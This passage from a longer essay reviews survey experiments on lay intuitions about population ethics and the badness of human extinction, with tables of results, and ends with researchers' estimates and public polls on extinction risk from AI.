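Reinstein quotes a more basic objection from The Unjournal's anonymous evaluator, who asks whether the responses are meaningful moral intuitions or "merely random behavior when forced into the utilitarian framework". Participants had no experience of choosing between populations and may have said whatever seemed socially appropriate. The happiness scale also doesn't account for people adapting, so someone at +100 would probably not stay there.

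The researchers can partly answer the concern that participants responded at random. In Study 2b, under 2% called a question senseless or said they didn't know, and in Study 3b the pattern was the same among people who calculated correctly. In Study 3c, people became steadily less favourable to the larger civilization as its happiness fell from +90 to +70 to +50, whereas random answers would have averaged out near the midpoint. The evaluator also writes, in the abstract of The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), that the data show ordinary people resisting "purely arithmetic approaches to population welfare", which would be unlikely if they had answered at random.

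The complaint about the framework is harder to dismiss. Study 3d excluded 67 of its 613 recruits because they would not accept that lives below 0 are not worth living. The evaluator suspects that such people may have good reasons for refusing. Someone who thinks that a life of suffering can still be worth living has a view about population ethics, which the experiment left out. Caviola and colleagues also concede that the "makes no sense" option in Study 2b was a poor fit for people who understand the question but think that neither population is better and that the two aren't equally good.

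The evaluator acknowledges that these problems affect the baseline answers more than the differences between experimental conditions. The finding about reflection is therefore more reliable than any claim about the exact level of happiness at which people stop wanting a larger population.

Reinstein recommends repeating the surveys in other countries with different wording. No direct replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but two British projects have studied a related question. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 300 people to evaluate life satisfaction for themselves and for others (*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, 2025). Participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) used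 a YouGov survey from August 2025 to estimate how much more weight the public gives to people with low wellbeing.

Neither project can show whether people prefer the total or the average view, because the two views always agree when the number of people is fixed. But on both views, it doesn't matter how evenly happiness is shared, so if people are averse to inequality, neither view fully describes what they value.

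### Whether lay intuitions are evidence in ethics

Even a perfect survey would not show that the majority is right. Caviola and colleagues warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from their results, since people's answers conflict with one another and sometimes with what the same people say on reflection. Philosophers face such conflicts too. Budolfson and Spears (2022) note in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal proofs have shown that nobody can avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up some other principle. Even if the public finds that conclusion unacceptable, philosophers need further reasons to decide which principle to give up.

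The researchers suggest that psychology might help by "debunking" some intuitions, or showing that they come from an unreliable process and so deserve less weight. Caviola and Greene (2024) defend this approach in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, using the footbridge case. In one study, 59% of people approved of dropping a man in front of a trolley through a trap door to save five others, but only 31% approved of pushing him by hand. Hardly anyone thinks that using one's hands matters morally, so the stronger reaction to pushing is suspect. This argument relies on the moral assumption that using one's hands doesn't matter, as well as on the data.

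The preference for better averages may have an equally suspect source. In an experiment by Daniel Bartels, people preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, apparently because they focused on the proportion saved. If the same habit leads people to prefer a world with an extra 1,000 people in agony, there is good reason to discount that preference, especially since participants rejected the idea when asked about it in general terms.

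The preference for 1,000 people at +100 over a billion at +50 is much harder to debunk. Caviola and Greene list insensitivity to numbers among the biases that make utilitarianism harder to accept. Insensitivity is clearly a mistake when the task is to rescue people who already exist, because each of them has as much to lose as the next. But the total view and its rivals disagree about whether each additional happy person adds as much value as the last. Calling people biased because they don't multiply happiness by the number of people would assume that the total view is correct.

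### What this means for the second premise

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Caviola and colleagues suggest that many people, especially after careful reflection, may support a broadly total view on which vast numbers of happy people would be extremely desirable. This goes further than their data. Participants who reflected still tended to prefer 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50. They might care about the number of future people but care more that those people have excellent lives.

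Study 3a varied only how many people were alive at the same time, so its results do not show that people see little value in a long future. A civilization with the median ideal size of 1.5 million, whose people live for 80 years, would include about 19 billion people over a million years, more than twice as many as are alive today. Someone could think that 10 billion people at once is too many and still want a happy civilization to last as long as possible, which none of the four experiments tested.

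## How people judge human extinction

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because he considered extinction uniquely bad, and he predicted that most people would disagree. Stefan Schubert, a psychologist who later tested the prediction, explains the comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019).

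The fourth longtermist premise combines Parfit's view, that extinction is far worse than the deaths it causes, with the claim that preventing extinction deserves top priority. The second claim needs separate evidence.

### Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) ran the test in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, which Goodwin did not co-author. They replaced Parfit's wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the share of people killed in the non-extinction outcome from 99% to 80%, to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction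 "uniquely bad".

The change from 99% to 80% should have made it easier to agree with Parfit. If 8 billion people are alive, the second difference is 1.6 billion deaths in this version, compared with 80 million in his. Most people still disagreed with him, as the first row of the table shows. The last column covers people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
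|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate victims, and by that standard near-extinction is almost as bad as extinction. The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken this focus. Both roughly doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. In the United States, the sterility version had a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance.

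A second explanation is that people don't think about the long term unless reminded. A short text saying that humanity could recover and go on to a long future also greatly raised the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The text may have hinted at the answer the researchers had in mind, but about half of the British participants and most of the Americans who read it still did not find extinction uniquely bad.

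Only the utopian version produced clear majorities among the public. It described a very long future without war, crime or depression, and so assumed the third premise, that the future will hold more good than bad. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, however, the average participant thought the future would be only slightly better than the present.

The same survey suggests that expectations about the future matter more to people than population ethics does. The better participants expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was (a correlation of 0.51). Believing that a new happy person makes the world better was much more weakly correlated with thinking extinction bad (0.22). Participants were also unsure about that belief, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better). This is weaker support for the first premise than Studies 2a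 and 2b provided.

The abstract reports 2,507 participants, although the samples of laypeople add up to 2,485. In both general-public samples that compared the catastrophes, people who scored higher on a short test of reflection were more likely to agree with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful reflection may lead people towards his view, but do not settle what part cognitive ability plays.

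### Whether people value humanity's survival for itself

People might want humanity to last for reasons that have nothing to do with future people's welfare. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, tested this by asking people to choose between a long future with few people at a time and a short one with many. The other two researchers were Goodwin and Joshua Lewis. In their example, one future has 1 million people at a time for 300,000 years and the other has 1 billion at a time for 300 years. Both contain the same amount of human life:

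- 1 million people × 300,000 years = 300 billion person-years
- 1 billion people × 300 years = 300 billion person-years

The total number of people and their happiness were also equal, so the total view and the average view both imply that neither future is better. People preferred the longer future. The researchers conclude that people value humanity's continued existence in addition to anyone's welfare.

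Other explanations are possible. People may prefer a million people at a time to a billion, since the median ideal size for a happy civilization in Study 3a of the earlier project was only 1.5 million. The shorter future also ends with a billion people alive, so anyone who imagined a violent end would have pictured a thousand times as many victims as in the longer future.

A better test would use population sizes where people prefer the larger one, as they did in Study 3a when choosing between 1,000 and 10,000 happy people. If people still preferred 1,000 people for 300,000 years to 10,000 people for 30,000 years, a dislike of large populations could not explain that preference.

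The study seems to have appeared only as a poster abstract, which doesn't include the number of participants or the strength of the preference. If the result holds up, people have a reason to oppose extinction that doesn't depend on the first premise. But it can't usually be a very strong reason, or more people would have agreed with Parfit. People may think of it mainly when there are no victims to think about.

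### How likely and how important people think extinction is

The same four researchers then studied how much people think society should do about extinction. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 participants, conducted between July 2022 and March 2024. Studies 1a and 1b asked Americans and Chinese people how likely extinction is, and how likely it would have to be for prevention to become "the very highest priority of governments and society in general".

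| | United States (185 people) | China (143 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction in the next 100 years would be bad | 69% | 70% |
| It would be neither good nor bad | 25% | 21% |
| It would be good | 6% | 9% |
| Median estimate of its likelihood | 5% | 15% |
| Median likelihood required for top priority | 30% | 40% |
| Participants who required more than they estimated | 71% | 64% |

The typical American participant thought extinction would have to be about six times as likely as it is before preventing it should be the top priority. The median threshold was lower in later American samples, at 20% and 22% among participants who received no intervention.

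Coleman and colleagues expected lower estimates in China, because people in collectivistic societies may worry less about technology and be more optimistic about the future. The Chinese median was higher, but neither the estimates nor the thresholds differed significantly between the countries. The samples were small, and 59 of the 202 Chinese recruits failed an attention check, so the comparison can't show much about national differences.

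The 5% figure is also uncertain. The researchers warn that such estimates may depend heavily on wording. In a public survey connected with a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. The thresholds may be just as sensitive to how the question is asked, since a scale from 0% to 100% doesn't encourage answers like 0.01%.

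Some participants in Study 1a also contradicted themselves. When the researchers asked whether reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, 63% agreed, but 71% gave a threshold above their own estimate, which implies that it should not be. At least a third of the sample must have done both. Some may have agreed because the question did not make them choose between reducing extinction risk and funding other causes.

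In Study 2, 251 Americans therefore ranked eight issues by importance. Extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.32, ahead of only transportation and car crashes. Healthcare came first (2.63), followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But extinction's ranks varied more than they would have if everyone had ranked the issues at random. Many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom, so the average describes few people's views well.

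Hopelessness does not explain the low average, since 92% of participants in Study 1a said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. However, Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that people may think the possible reduction is too small to justify much spending.

The strongest reasons participants gave for thinking extinction would be bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The researchers also asked Americans to rank the possible causes, but reported the results only in a supplement. In Studies 3 and 4, they mentioned advanced AI only as one example of a cause, alongside nuclear war, an asteroid impact and an engineered pandemic. The 5% and 30% figures are for extinction from any cause.

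### Two attempts to change people's priorities

In Study 3, the researchers tried to make the scale of extinction more vivid for half of 1,000 Americans. These participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. They then answered the same question about extinction. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for participants who had not considered the city.

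Even 9.5% is very high for someone who multiplies deaths by probabilities. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city, so they should prioritize preventing extinction over preventing the city's certain destruction once the probability of extinction exceeds 1 in 8,000, or about 0.01%.

The lower thresholds did not noticeably change how participants wanted to divide resources between extinction prevention and five current issues. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritize the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize extinction prevention), the average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the others. Coleman and colleagues infer that people don't set priorities by comparing the likelihood of extinction with a threshold.

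This evidence is weaker than it looks. The city question reduced the share of participants whose threshold exceeded their estimate from 75% to 63%, a drop of about one person in eight. If each of those people had moved two points towards extinction prevention, the average would have risen by only 0.25 points. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the study can't rule out a rise of that size.

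Both averages are also above zero, which means participants slightly favored extinction prevention over the current issues. Study 2 had suggested the opposite. In Study 4, which apparently asked about current issues all together instead of one at a time, the average was −0.68. But in Schubert and colleagues' preliminary survey, people rated work on extinction risk as more important to fund than areas such as education and health care. Whether the public puts extinction above everyday problems seems to depend a lot on how researchers ask.

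In Study 4, half of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most learned the method, with 85% solving at least two of three practice problems. The researchers then told them to apply it to extinction.

The training made almost no difference to participants' thresholds or priorities. But it lowered the median estimate of the likelihood of extinction, from 12% among untrained participants to 5% among trained ones. As a result, more trained participants had a threshold above their estimate (77%, compared with 61%), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that people may not have known how to apply the method to extinction, may already have been reasoning roughly this way, or may have fairly fixed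 priorities.

Both interventions were about probabilities and the size of a disaster. Neither seems to have included a prompt to imagine a long and happy future, which had the largest effect in Schubert and colleagues' experiments. Such a prompt might change people's priorities as well as their judgments of how bad extinction is.

Coleman and colleagues also did not rigorously examine how much people prioritize those alive today. People who do so may think relieving present suffering matters more than safeguarding humanity's future. The researchers recommend comparing extinction with catastrophes that leave survivors, and asking about specific causes of extinction rather than extinction in general.

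### Extinction from AI

Even someone who sees no value in creating future people has a reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone alive. If there is a 5% chance of losing about 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million. Reducing the chance by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. This argument doesn't need the first or second premise. (Some victims of a later extinction would be people not yet born, but their deaths count even on the intuition of neutrality, since they would exist anyway.)

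By this argument, extinction is a huge problem but not necessarily the biggest. Spread over a century, 400 million deaths is 4 million a year, while roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes. Someone who cares only about deaths could reasonably rank healthcare higher. At a 30% risk, the expected toll would be 24 million a year and the comparison would be much closer. There is no sign that participants reasoned this way, and anyone who did would have had no reason to lower their threshold after thinking about one city. The comparison also ignores how many deaths another dollar would prevent, and a neglected risk could still come first on that measure.

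Some AI researchers' estimates are well above 5%. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes the personal estimate of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, that the chance of AI killing all humans is "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". That is below the 30% threshold, but the threshold was for a whole century. A constant risk of 10% per decade would pass 30% within forty years. If most of the danger falls in the next decade, though, the total for the century could stay well below 30%.

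*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher personal estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

People who announce their estimates may be more worried than their colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The figures for extinction alone might be lower. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track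 records. AI would meet the public's 30% threshold for being the top priority only if the more pessimistic researchers are right.

Even if the public came to share their pessimism, its priorities might not change. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not rank AI that high.

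Most people would use "likely" for a chance well above 30%, the typical threshold in Study 1a, so these voters should put extinction first if they share that threshold. The poll supports Coleman and colleagues' suspicion that priorities don't follow from beliefs about likelihood. But some voters may have been thinking of the distant future, and then it makes sense to worry about other things first.

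In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This concern has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has stayed close to 45%.

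People can support action against a risk without ranking it first. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Fear of extinction need not be the main reason, since 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.
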